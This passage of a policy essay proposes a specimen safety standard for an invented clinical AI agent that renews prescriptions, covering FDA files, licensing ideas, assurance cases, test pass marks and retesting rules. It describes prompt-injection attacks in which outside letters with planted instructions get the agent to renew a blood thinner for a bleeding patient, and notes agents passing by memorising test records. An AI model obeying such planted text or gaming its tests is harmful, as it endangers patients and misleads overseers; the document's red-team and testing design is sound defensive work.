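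Changes made after testing are a more common problem. Suppose the model's supplier runs a filter that removes suspicious instructions before the model reads them. The renewal agent's maker doesn't know about the filter, but the agent passes its attack tests partly because of it. If the supplier later loosens the filter to reduce complaints from programmers, the agent becomes easier to manipulate even though nobody has changed the agent.

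FDA's August discussion paper raises a partial remedy, the voluntary confidential file mentioned earlier. FDA already accepts such "master files" from companies that supply materials and components. The supplier sends confidential information to FDA and allows a device maker to refer to it, so FDA's reviewers can read it without the device maker seeing it. For a foundation model, a useful file might cover the sources of the training data, known weaknesses, built-in filters and the update policy.

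This would help FDA judge the risk of poisoning without making the supplier reveal its methods to every customer. But the hospital, the independent laboratory and the manufacturer would know no more than before. A supplier could also decline to file, and may well do so if medicine is a small part of its business.

The file would also describe the model rather than the product patients use, and the product's surrounding software affects how well it resists attacks. Bergman similarly criticizes a White House executive order on voluntary review of frontier models before release. He argues that the review covers the model, but clinical risk arises where the model is deployed.

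The manufacturer could solve some of these problems with a contract that requires the supplier to keep one version available, give notice before changing filters and permit adversarial testing, which the supplier's ordinary terms of use may forbid. A start-up may lack the bargaining power to get such terms. If FDA expected every master file to include a commitment to report changes, small manufacturers would benefit without having to negotiate.

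### Licensing an agent like a clinician

Some researchers would replace or supplement product testing with a licence. The table compares four versions of the idea.

| Proposal | What the AI must do | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues (2025) | Pass exams in defined skills, then a supervised pilot at an accredited centre | A new federal board, with roles for FDA and state medical boards |
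| Patel and Blumenthal (2026) | Meet the standards of doctors' certification exams, then work under supervision | FDA or a public-private review board |
| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) | Match the median human score in licensing exams, then treat a set number of patients under supervision | A new office in the federal health department |
| Cicero Institute's model bill (2026) | Perform as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" to move beyond a provisional licence | The state |

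*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) proposes licensing agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. An agent that passed its exams and supervised period would get a one- or two-year licence for a defined task in a defined setting. In Bergman's example, an agent in a rural clinic could take histories and recommend next steps, but it couldn't prescribe without a clinician. The renewal agent would therefore need a broader licence than that one.

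Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard argue that nobody can evaluate every possible interaction before release, so oversight should continue throughout an AI tool's working life, as it does for doctors. In *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, Craven (2026) reports that they call their plan an oversight mechanism and not a regulatory scheme. Google would itself be subject to whatever system emerged. Chevon Rariy, who sits on the FDA's digital health advisory committee, welcomed the proposal but told Craven it would need validation well beyond academic hospitals. She also doubted that overworked clinicians could check every output.

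Licensing is useful because it limits an agent to named tasks, requires supervised work before independence and gives somebody the power to withdraw permission. Bressman and colleagues also propose a public database of AI systems that have been disciplined, which would help a hospital learn of a failure elsewhere.

The exams are the weakest part because the best models already do so well on medical questions that requiring a median human score would exclude few of them, and because the questions contain no planted instructions. None of the four proposals, as these accounts describe them, includes an adversarial test. The supervised period would be more informative, but ordinary patients would seldom attack the agent hard enough to show how it responds.

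A multi-year licence also suits people better than software. If the supplier updates the foundation model every four months, a two-year licence would cover six versions, but the examiners would have tested only one. Bressman and colleagues propose rerunning updated benchmarks every year, which would still leave some versions untested.

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, call the idea of licensing AI "a clever thought experiment". Their editorial says it would be difficult in practice to decide who is responsible and to find regulators with enough expertise. A medical board can question a doctor and take away that doctor's livelihood, but with an agent it would have to choose whether to hold the manufacturer, the model's supplier or the hospital responsible.

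The Cicero Institute's bill would license the company. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) objects that software would make the decisions while the bill shields the one physician in the arrangement from automatic liability. The state would have 90 days to decide on an application, after which the company would receive a provisional licence on its own sworn statement. This is a serious weakness because a small state office could easily need more than 90 days to arrange a single round of independent attack tests. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa this year.

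The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, uses "licensure" more narrowly. Its October framework would authorise an AI system for a defined clinical function, and says clinical authority "should be earned through evidence". AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* rules out a physician's licence for AI. Doctors have an obvious interest in that position, but authorising a function is more practical than licensing a provider, because a tester can design cases for "renews statins at the same dose" but not for "practises medicine".

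### Gottlieb's framework for academic hospitals

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of FDA now at the American Enterprise Institute, has separately proposed that Congress create specific rules for AI models developed and used in-house by academic medical centres, the large hospitals that also teach and do research. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he argues that such systems should neither count as commercial medical devices nor go unregulated. Three experts interviewed by RAPS supported the plan.

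There is a good case for treating these hospitals differently. A centre that builds its own renewal agent knows its laboratory's delays, has the records to test the agent with and can correct a fault the same day. If it had to follow the same process as a company selling to thousands of hospitals, it might abandon a useful tool or never improve it.

But the same institution would then build, test and deploy the agent. Its clinicians might hesitate to fail a colleague's project, and a large research hospital may have excellent doctors and statisticians but nobody who specialises in attacking AI systems. An agent built in-house is also no less exposed to manipulation than a commercial one, since patients and outside clinics can send it the same messages and letters. If Congress adopts lighter rules for these centres, it could still require an outside red team, and it would need to specify what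 happens when a centre shares its agent with a smaller hospital that can't test it.

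## How could a clinical standard write these requirements down?

A standard for the renewal agent needs pass marks, and someone must be able to explain where each one came from. Device makers normally take these acceptance criteria from design inputs, the written requirements that a product's design has to meet. If one input is that the agent must use the newest kidney test, the criterion might be that it does so in all 119 test records. FDA acknowledges in its August 2026 discussion paper that generative AI gives varied outputs but, as Lenz points out, doesn't discuss how to write design inputs for such a product. Lenz thinks this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or testing.

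### From a claim to a pass mark

Safety engineers already connect requirements with tests through an assurance case, which consists of a claim, evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The claim might be that the agent renews metformin only for patients whose kidneys can clear it, and the evidence would be the test results. The argument could be that a renewal is safe if the agent finds the newest kidney function result, applies the right limit and doesn't let anyone else's text override either step. Each of these smaller claims then gets its own test. A reviewer who reads the argument may notice that nobody has checked whether the laboratory's results are up to date when the agent reads them, a gap that would be much harder to spot in a folder of test scores.

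Nuclear power and aviation have long used assurance cases about safety, usually called safety cases. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), AI developers have taken a serious interest in them since 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks.

The University of York developed a version for machine learning called AMLAS. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) divide the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, the developer produces evidence and writes a section of the argument by filling in a template.

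The second stage turns a danger into a number that a tester can check. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) use the example of a self-driving car that might miss a stop sign. They first ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then consider how many signs the car will meet, how many video frames will show each one and how much distance the car needs to stop. The result is a requirement that the software detect a stop sign in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. They also require this kind of performance in rain, fog and glare.

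The same steps work for the renewal agent. Hawkins and colleagues suggest three sources for the acceptable level of risk: the performance of an existing system, existing standards, and the views of experts and users. Suppose a standards committee considers all three and decides to tolerate at most one hospital admission per 40,000 renewals of any drug.

If one unsafe metformin renewal in 50 leads to an admission, the agent may make at most 50 unsafe renewals in 40,000 requests. If 5% of those requests come with a reason to refuse, the agent may wrongly renew at most 50 of these 2,000, or 2.5%. A test of 119 such requests with no wrong renewals supports that limit with 95% confidence. For a blood thinner, perhaps one unsafe renewal in 5 leads to an admission, which lowers the limit to 0.25% and raises the number of test requests to 1,197.

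All of these inputs are invented, but a critic can challenge each one separately. For example, a cardiologist who thinks that one in three unsafe blood thinner renewals leads to a hospital admission can work out how that would change the pass mark.

Other parts of the product can help it meet its limit. If ordinary code blocks nine out of ten of the model's unsafe metformin renewals, the product can stay within the limit even if the model gets up to 25% of the risky requests wrong. But the code has to work in the cases where the model fails, for example by fetching the newest kidney result itself.

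AMLAS doesn't completely fit the renewal agent. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for traditional machine learning, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models. Its third and fourth stages cover the training data and the training itself, which the agent's maker usually can't inspect. The maker would have to replace those stages with more testing of the finished product and whatever information its supplier agrees to share.

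Medical AI companies don't always connect test scores to harm. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) describes workshops with two such companies. One had a breast-screening product, and the other predicted which patients would need unplanned care. Both judged the safety of their models mostly by performance scores, without explicitly deriving those scores from the safety needs of the wider system. Two companies are too few to show how common this is.

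### Which conditions belong in the test?

A pass mark also depends on which cases the test includes. Xian, Baker and colleagues, in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (2025), examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found that about 31% had no robustness assessment. The most common evidence, for a third of the models, was consistent performance across several datasets, which is weak support because usually nobody knows how the datasets differ. Only about 10% had results on data from an external site.

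Xian and colleagues propose that each task have a specification listing the realistic conditions most likely to make the model fail. A generic robustness test might change a fixed number of random letters in a patient's record. A test based on a specification would misspell a drug's name or replace it with a similar one, as a tired clinician might.

Their example for a pharmacy chatbot covers missing patient information, drug interactions, drugs that don't exist, conversations of up to 12 turns, and requests for prescription drugs, which the chatbot must refuse. A developer can turn each item into a few tests.

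This is a good way to choose test conditions, but the example has no pass marks and leaves out hostile instructions, although Xian and colleagues discuss prompt injection elsewhere in the paper. A specification for the renewal agent would have to add letters with hostile instructions planted in them and take its pass marks from the calculation above.

### A specimen standard

The example below is for the invented renewal agent. Its numbers are also invented, and no standards body has proposed it. It sorts each of the agent's functions into one of three tiers, using roughly the same two axes as FDA's grid.

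| Tier | What the agent does | Example | Attack testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafts an action for a clinician to approve, where a mistake would seldom do serious harm | Drafts statin renewals | 10 campaigns by the manufacturer's testers |
| 2 | Acts alone where a mistake would seldom do serious harm, or drafts where it could | Renews statins; drafts blood thinner renewals | 29 campaigns by an outside team |
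| 3 | Acts alone where a mistake could kill or cause lasting injury | Renews blood thinners or metformin | 59 campaigns by an outside team |

A campaign is one tester's series of up to 100 adaptive messages or letters, as in the earlier calculation. Even if every campaign fails, a similar tester's chance of success could be as high as 26% in Tier 1, 10% in Tier 2 and 5% in Tier 3.

The tier determines who attacks the product during testing and how much clinical evidence the product needs. The harm calculation sets the accuracy pass mark, which can therefore differ between two drugs in the same tier.

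The first four clauses cover what the agent may do and how well it does it.

| Clause and requirement | Test method | Acceptance criterion | Evidence | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Intended use.** The agent shall act only on the drugs, patients and settings in its release statement. | 299 requests that fall outside the statement, such as a question about chest pain | The agent declines every request or passes it to a clinician | Release statement, test cases, logs | Manufacturer |
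| **2. Accuracy.** The agent shall read the required results before acting and shall not renew a drug when the record gives a reason to refuse. | New test records, some with the reason on a second page of results or in a clinic letter, plus ordinary requests | No unsafe renewal in 119 metformin cases or 1,197 blood thinner cases; on ordinary requests, at least as accurate as a typical clinician | Clinicians' answer key, scores, logs | Manufacturer |
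| **3. Manipulation.** Text from outsiders shall not cause a renewal that could do severe harm. | Adaptive campaigns against the finished product through every channel, and 10 against a copy with a known weakness | No successful campaign against the product; at least 9 of 10 succeed against the weakened copy | List of channels, testers' records, clinicians' harm grades | Manufacturer, with an outside team in Tiers 2 and 3 |
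| **4. Permissions.** Software outside the model shall refuse every order that the agent has no authority to place. | Send each forbidden type of order directly to that software | The software refuses every order | List of permissions, test script | Manufacturer; the hospital repeats the test after installation |

The weakened copy in clause 3 is the positive control that Kaur recommends. Clause 4 needs far fewer tests because ordinary code, unlike the model, normally treats identical orders the same way.

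The next three clauses cover the people around the agent.

| Clause and requirement | Test method | Acceptance criterion | Evidence | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5. Escalation.** The agent shall send every warning sign to a clinician on duty and handle routine requests itself. | 299 conversations that contain a warning sign, some of them vaguely worded, and 500 routine requests | No missed warning signs; at most 25 routine requests escalated; a clinician opens every urgent case within an hour | Scripts, logs, waiting times | Manufacturer for recognising the sign, hospital for answering it |
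| **6. Human oversight.** Clinicians who approve drafts shall be able to catch the agent's mistakes. | A simulated clinic with 2,000 drafts, of which 100 contain planted errors | Clinicians stop at least 90 of the 100; otherwise the function counts as acting alone | Clinicians' decisions, review times | Manufacturer, with the hospital's clinicians |
| **7. Patient groups.** The agent shall be safe for every group in its release statement. | A separate sample for each group, such as pregnant patients or people with severe kidney disease | No unsafe renewal in 59 risky cases per group; needless refusals at most 5 percentage points above average | Results for each group | Manufacturer |

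Clause 5 sets limits on both missed warnings and needless referrals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA to consider both errors, since either can harm patients and burden the health system.

Clause 6 prevents a manufacturer from reaching a lower tier just by adding an "approve" button. If clinicians click it without catching the agent's errors, the agent is in effect acting alone. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues likewise want developers to consider automation bias when they rely on a person as a safeguard.

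Clause 7 is a compromise. A sample of 59 cases with no failures still allows a failure rate of up to 5% in a group, twice the metformin limit. Testing every group as thoroughly as the whole population would be safer but much more expensive. If a manufacturer can't find 59 suitable cases for a group, it has to remove that group from the release statement.

The last three clauses depend heavily on the hospital.

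| Clause and requirement | Test method | Acceptance criterion | Evidence | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8. Clinical evidence.** The agent shall prove itself on real requests before patients depend on it. | Tier 1: 299 past requests. Tier 2: also 2,995 live requests in shadow deployment. Tier 3: also 299 renewals of each high-risk drug with a clinician's prior approval | No unsafe decision at any stage | Reviewers' decisions, including their disagreements | Hospital, with reviewers independent of the manufacturer |
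| **9. Logging.** The log shall allow an outsider to reconstruct every action. | An auditor picks 59 cases at random and works only from the log | In all 59, the auditor can establish what the agent read, did and told the patient, and which version was running | Logs, auditor's notes | Manufacturer builds the log, hospital keeps it |
| **10. Stopping.** A named person shall be able to stop the agent at any hour. | Four unannounced drills a year, including one at night and one in the middle of a task | No order leaves more than five minutes after the command; a clinician takes over every open request that day | Records of the drills | Hospital |

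The specimen assigns most of the work to the manufacturer, as the provider groups in Vaidya's report wanted, and gives the hospital only the duties that depend on its own staff, patients and systems. For example, a manufacturer can build a stop button but can't make sure that someone at the hospital is available to press it.

### When the agent fails a clause

Suppose the agent passes every clause except the third. In 4 of the 59 campaigns, testers use a letter from an outside clinic to get it to renew a blood thinner for a patient who has reported bleeding. The manufacturer and the hospital have four choices.

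To fix the fault, the manufacturer could have ordinary code set a flag whenever a patient reports bleeding, and allow only a clinician to clear it. Even if a false letter misled the agent, the flag would stop it from sending the prescription. Clause 3 would require 59 new campaigns, at a cost of about $177,000 by the earlier estimate. Clause 5 would also require a retest, because the flag might send too many harmless nosebleeds to clinicians.

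The manufacturer could **narrow the agent's permissions** by removing blood thinners from its list, and then repeat only the short test in clause 4. If blood thinners make up 4% of the hospital's 40,000 yearly renewals, clinicians would have to handle 1,600 renewals themselves, which would take about 133 hours a year at five minutes each. Stopping the agent from reading outside letters would be a worse restriction, because some of those letters tell patients to stop a drug.

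**Adding review**, with a clinician approving every blood thinner renewal, would move the function to Tier 2. But a false letter could persuade the clinician too, as apparently supportive sources did in the dermatology experiment. The outside team would therefore have to run its 29 campaigns with clinicians in place and count an attack as successful if a clinician approves the prescription.

Withholding release is the right choice if the same letters also work for most other drugs, or if the manufacturer can't explain why they work.

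It is probably best to release this agent with blood thinners excluded and work on a fix for the next version. Before release, the testers should try the four successful letters on every other drug group, because a weakness in how the agent reads letters is unlikely to affect only one group.

The standard should also require manufacturers to report every campaign, including those from failed attempts. Otherwise a manufacturer could repeat the 59 campaigns on an unchanged agent until it passed.

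### Which changes void which evidence?

The agent's parts will change once it is in use. Those that may change include the model, prompts, retrieval strategy, guardrails and user interface, according to Hall Render. Testing against all ten clauses after every change would be wasteful, so the table shows which tests the specimen would require again.

| Change | Clauses to test again | Reason |
|---|---|---|
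| New version of the foundation model | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8 | The model influences every decision, and its mistakes may become harder for clinicians to spot |
| New instructions in the prompt | 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 | A sentence added to prevent one error can cause another |
| New tool, or a new description of an old one | 3, 4 and 9, and the cases in 2 that use the tool | It opens a channel for attacks and may allow new actions |
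| New retrieved source, such as another set of guidelines | 3 for that channel, and the cases in 2 that rely on it | The source may be wrong, outdated or easy for outsiders to edit |
| New drug or wider permissions | All ten for the new function | No earlier test covered it |
| Narrower permissions | 4, and the queue times in 5 | Clinicians receive more cases |
| New laboratory or messaging system at the hospital | 5, 8, 9 and 10 at that hospital | Delays and missing data depend on local systems |

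The retest for clause 8 can be shorter if the change is small. For a new version of the same model, the hospital might repeat the shadow deployment but skip the period of prior approval if the agent's decisions on the old cases haven't changed much.

A change control plan lets the manufacturer agree with a regulator in advance on how to handle some of these changes. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI devices. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that once FDA authorises a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each.

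StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists three parts of each plan: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. For the renewal agent, the description might cover a move to the next version of the same supplier's model, with no new permissions. The protocol would list the clauses to repeat and their pass marks. The impact assessment might cover the risk that the new version refuses more requests, and how the manufacturer would detect this. Allowing the agent to change doses would fall outside the plan and need FDA's review.

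Some experts doubt that these plans suit foundation models. In *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026), Yang, Liu and Liu consider them better for planned, limited changes than for unexpected shifts in a model's behaviour. A manufacturer can't describe in detail what the next model will do differently, because even its developer may not know.

The plan could specify the tests in detail and leave the description of the new model fairly general. Innolitics compares this to "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". That makes sense for a routine update, as long as the tests are broad enough. A new model might fail in a way that no existing test covers, which is why the specimen includes shadow deployment in the retest.

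### When the supplier changes the model

The supplier may also change the foundation model without asking the agent's maker. If the contract guarantees notice and access to the old version, the maker can keep patients on the old version until the new one passes its tests. Hall Render advises companies to check for audit rights and contingency plans as well. According to Covington, FDA has asked which contractual and technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to such updates.

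The most obvious technical control is to repeat a fixed set of tests every night. In 2024 Innolitics asked FDA whether this would be enough to catch a cloud company changing its model unexpectedly. Nightly tests would catch large changes. If an update makes the agent mishandle 2% of cases like those in the test, a run of 200 different cases has a 98% chance of including at least one failure. If the update affects only 0.1% of cases, the chance is 18%, and repeating the same 200 cases the next night adds little.

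The specimen would therefore need a rule for unannounced changes. As soon as the manufacturer learns of one, from the supplier or a failed test, the agent stops sending prescriptions and only drafts them for clinicians. It regains its permissions one function at a time as it passes the retests. If the change also makes the drafts unsafe, the hospital stops the agent completely under clause 10.

The same rule would work if a supplier retires the old version before the new one has passed. Security repairs may need to be installed immediately, because waiting could leave patients exposed to a known attack, but the agent should still go back to drafting until the tests are complete.

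Performance can also get worse when no part of the system has changed, for example because patients or hospital workflows have changed. Lenz notes that FDA's quality rules require new verification after a design change, a requirement that gradual drift may never trigger. An expiry date on the evidence would close this gap, and it would also be useful because attackers keep improving.

### Can small companies afford it?

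The specimen would be expensive. Each set of Tier 3 attack tests would cost $177,000. If two clinicians each spent ten minutes on every one of the 1,197 blood thinner cases, they would need about 400 hours between them. Paperwork adds to the burden. AMLAS produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied it to a single component of a car's emergency braking system. One company that Laher and colleagues consulted warned that engineers might see safety work as a distraction from their main job. Yang, Liu and Liu list unequal compliance burdens and excessive documentation among the limitations of their framework.

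Small companies can reasonably object to the paperwork, because both companies in the workshops had already produced much of the content that AMLAS's first stage requires, but in other documents. The specimen should therefore let manufacturers point to existing files, such as the hazard log that DCB0129 requires, instead of rewriting them. A standards body could also publish a template argument for renewal agents. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous, so each manufacturer would have to justify every assumption for its own product.

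The case for fewer tests is weaker, because a patient's risk doesn't depend on the company's size. A start-up can begin in Tier 1, where its own staff may run the attack tests, and pay for outside testing once it has customers. Hospitals could also share the cost of the outside team through a common fund. A small company might still decide that Tier 3 isn't worth the money, which may be the right outcome for blood thinners.

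### Will manufacturers teach to the test?

Once a standard is public, manufacturers will build products to pass it. If clause 2 leads them to build agents that always open the second page of results, patients benefit. But an agent could also pass by memorising the test records.

Innolitics likes the idea of a common exam because reviewers could compare scores across products. But a common exam is also the easiest kind for developers to train for, and the specimen lets the manufacturer choose its own cases, so clause 2 needs an amendment. The standard should publish the kinds of case and the pass marks, while an independent organisation writes new cases for each release and keeps them private until the test. A manufacturer that fails would get different cases next time and would have to disclose how many times it has tried.

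The organisation could publish each set after use, so that clinicians can challenge the answer key, and then retire it.

### Won't attackers move faster than the text?

The current edition of ISO 14971 dates from 2019, before products like the renewal agent existed. A clause that named particular attacks would soon be out of date. Clause 3 avoids part of this problem because it specifies the testers' effort and the result they must fail to achieve, but lets them choose the attacks. Testers could therefore use new methods without any change to the wording.

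However, an old pass loses value as attackers improve, and the weakened copy is a poor check if its known flaw has become very easy to exploit. Evidence under clause 3 of the specimen should therefore expire after 12 months. The list of channels and known types of attack should sit in an annex that a small expert group can update every few months. If somebody publishes an attack that works on a similar agent, the manufacturer should have 30 days to test its own product. In urgent cases, the agent should only draft renewals in the meantime.

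Repeating 59 campaigns every year would make the cost problem worse. If the product hasn't changed, 29 might be a reasonable compromise, although a tester with the latest methods could then have up to a 10% chance of success.

### Would the standard delay useful care?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. For the renewal agent, the delay might be about six months: three for the simulated tests, one for shadow deployment and a little over two for clinicians to approve 299 blood thinner renewals. The hospital would handle about 20,000 renewals in that time. If 1% of those patients ran out of tablets while waiting for a clinician, and the agent would have prevented half of these cases, the delay would leave 100 people without their medicine, some of whom could be seriously harmed.

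The tiers already avoid much of this delay, because the hospital doesn't have to finish testing the agent on blood thinners before letting it renew statins. To reduce the delay further, the specimen should let the agent draft renewals as soon as it passes the Tier 1 requirements, and count that period towards the evidence for higher tiers. To limit automation bias, clinicians should decide a random fifth of requests before seeing the agent's draft, and only those decisions would count as evidence.

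Slow assessors are another possible cause of delay. The standard could give them 60 days to review a complete file and make them publish their reasons if they miss the deadline. It shouldn't treat a missed deadline as approval, because a backlog at the assessor's office isn't evidence that the agent is safe.
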